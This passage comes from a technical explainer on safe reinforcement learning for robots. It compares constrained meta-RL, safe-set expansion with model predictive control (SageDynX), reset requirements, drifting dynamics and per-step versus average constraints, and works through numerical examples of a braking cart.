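Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a stronger result for a similar idea in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. Meta reinforcement learning trains on many related tasks so that a new one takes less time to learn. Ni and Kamgarpour draw many simulated versions of the robot from a distribution and keep enough of them to represent nearly all the others. They compute a near-optimal policy for each version they keep, plus a single cautious policy that is safe on all of them with margin ξ.

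On the real system, the algorithm picks the most promising candidate. At the start of each episode, it runs the candidate with probability α and the cautious policy otherwise. If the measured rewards and costs differ too much from the simulated ones, the algorithm drops the candidate as wrong for this robot. If they agree, α rises towards 1.

With high probability, every mixture meets the expected-cost constraint. The number of real runs depends on how many simulated versions it takes to represent the distribution, not on the size of the robot's state space. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

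The conditions are severe, however. The real robot has to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and one of the retained versions must match it to within ε at every state and action, measured in total variation. The theorem requires

(8L + 18) · ε ≤ ξ, with L = 1/(1−γ) + 2γ/(1−γ)².

For γ = 0.9, the constraint total can range from −10 to 10. With a margin of ξ = 1, ε can be at most 0.00065, so no outcome's probability may differ between the simulator and the robot by more than 0.065 percentage points. No realistic simulator of a robot with little noise would be that accurate.

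A mixture can also be safe on average while including a dangerous policy. With the same numbers, the formula for the first increase gives α = 3.6%. The mixture would then meet the constraint even if the candidate caused the greatest possible harm in every run, because the cautious policy's margin makes up for it. But the robot would still run the harmful policy in about one episode in 28.

The algorithm has not been tried on a robot. Its only experiment used a 7 × 7 grid in which a random fraction of moves went wrong. In ten test grids, it stayed within the constraint and lost about half as much reward during learning as the best competing algorithm.

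### Expanding the safe set directly

SOOPER only checks whether the fallback could rescue the current run, without calculating a safe set. Exact methods for computing safe sets are too slow to repeat while a robot is moving, so engineers usually compute the sets beforehand for one fixed model. In 2020, Jennifer Shih, Franziska Meier and Akshara Rai proposed learning a safe control policy in simulation and using it to generate new safe sets online. The robot starts with a conservative set, which the method updates as the robot learns more about its dynamics. They applied the method to a three-link arm and a quadrotor. Because a learned policy generates the sets, a set can only be as reliable as that policy and the assumed limits on the dynamics.

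Prajapat and colleagues prove that a robot can expand its knowledge safely without ever returning to a starting position. Their algorithm, SageDynX, uses *model predictive control*, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and plans again. The robot starts in a known safe set, where it could stay forever under every plausible model. Each plan must meet two conditions:

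- On every plausible model, the robot respects all limits and ends up back in the safe set.
- On at least one plausible model, it passes through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain.

The robot may never reach that uncertain state, because the model's predicted path could be wrong, but it learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the robot collects data near the uncertain state. If the paths diverge, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the data from that point are informative.

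To make this precise, let H be the number of planned steps and η the largest possible noise. The width of the model's error band changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, and one step stretches differences by at most a factor of L. To be sure of finding a state with uncertainty of at least ε_c, the robot has to aim for one with uncertainty of at least

ε_c + L_w · S · (ε_c + η), where S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1).

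With L = 1 and L_w = 0.05, this is 2.65·ε_c + 1.65·η for 20 steps and about 131·(ε_c + η) for 100 steps. At 100 steps, the robot would treat almost everything as known well enough and stop exploring early, so the method suits short plans or robots whose controllers shrink differences.

After a limited number of such plans, no safely reachable state has uncertainty above the threshold. SageDynX usually stops sooner, because it ends exploration when the best reward possible under any plausible model is close to the reward it can guarantee under all of them. It also replans as soon as it has new data, so the robot always has a safe way back but rarely has to take it.

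The guarantee covers only policies that the robot can reach by gradual changes without passing through unsafe ones. For example, a legged robot in front of a ditch may be safe if it makes a small hop or a huge leap, but not if it makes a medium jump. If it lengthened its jumps gradually, it would land in the ditch before it got to the huge leap.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone following a heart-shaped path and on a simulated race car. In both cases, its regret was about a tenth of the regret of either a robot that never learned or one that explored before starting the task. Each plan for the simulated car took 32 ms on average to compute. The race car in the SOOPER trials needs a new command every 17 ms, so the planner would have to be faster or send several commands from each plan.

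SageDynX needs an initial set of plausible models, a safe set that holds for all of them, and some earlier data. A simulator is optional, but one with a valid error bound could supply the models, and an engineer could derive the safe set from them. Hovering is an obvious starting point for a drone's safe set, as is being parked for a car's, but a robot that has to keep moving to stay upright may have no safe set that anyone can verify.

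### Resets

SOOPER, SafeAPT and Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm all learn in episodes, so the robot has to return to its starting state after each one. In a simulator, this takes no time and carries no risk. On hardware, a person may have to carry the robot back, or the robot has to drive back under a policy that also needs to be safe. The theorems do not cover harm done during the return. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single uninterrupted run as an open problem for their approach.

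SageDynX works without resets only because it assumes that the robot can travel between any two states in its safe set within a fixed time, whichever plausible model is correct. A drone in open air can probably do this, but a robot that has fallen on its back cannot, so the method must prevent the first fall.

### Changing dynamics

All the guarantees above assume that the dynamics stay the same. SOOPER and SageDynX keep only the models consistent with all data so far and permanently exclude the rest. This is efficient as long as the robot doesn't change.

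Suppose the cart has narrowed its estimate of its braking rate to between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s², and wear then weakens the brakes to 2.7 m/s². From 2 m/s, the cart now needs 0.84 m to stop. It starts braking 0.81 m from the wall and hits it at about 0.4 m/s. The original prior would have prevented the collision because it allowed for rates as low as 2.5 m/s², but learning had removed that margin.

One remedy is to widen the plausible range as the last measurement gets older. If the engineer assumes that the braking rate can drift by at most 0.1 m/s² per week, then two weeks after the last measurement, the plausible range is 2.7 to 3.3 m/s², and the robot has to start braking at 0.86 m. Each new stop narrows the range again. This method replaces the assumption of constant dynamics with an assumed limit on how fast they change, so it does not help against sudden changes such as a heavier load or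 a wet floor.

The low-speed tests that expose a wrong prior can also detect later changes in the robot. If the cart made a slow test stop each morning, it could detect worn brakes before its first fast run and return to its original, more cautious prior.

### Limits on the average and limits at every moment

SOOPER's budget and Ni and Kamgarpour's constraint apply to an expected total, while SageDynX keeps the robot within its limits at every time step. Prajapat and colleagues point out that a policy that respects limits at every step also satisfies the corresponding limit on average, but a policy that satisfies the average limit may still exceed the limits at some steps.

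The drawback of a limit at every moment is the extra room it needs. Suppose uneven ground shifts the cart by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. A stop from 2 m/s takes about 72 steps. Independent shifts partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of 8.5 mm, and an extra 2.5 cm is enough for all but about one stop in 700. But a limit at every moment must allow for the worst case, in which all 72 shifts push the cart towards the wall. If each shift can be as large as 3 mm, the cart would need an extra 22 cm, which is more than the 19 cm it gained by learning about its brakes.

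Prajapat and colleagues say their bound on the noise may be too conservative and suggest replacing it with a probability limit on each constraint. Wendl and colleagues start from the weaker kind of guarantee and list high-probability limits on particular states as future work. For the cart, such a limit could allow at most one stop in 1,000 to touch the wall. This would need only a few centimetres more room than a limit on the average and, unlike that limit, would directly restrict how often the cart may crash.
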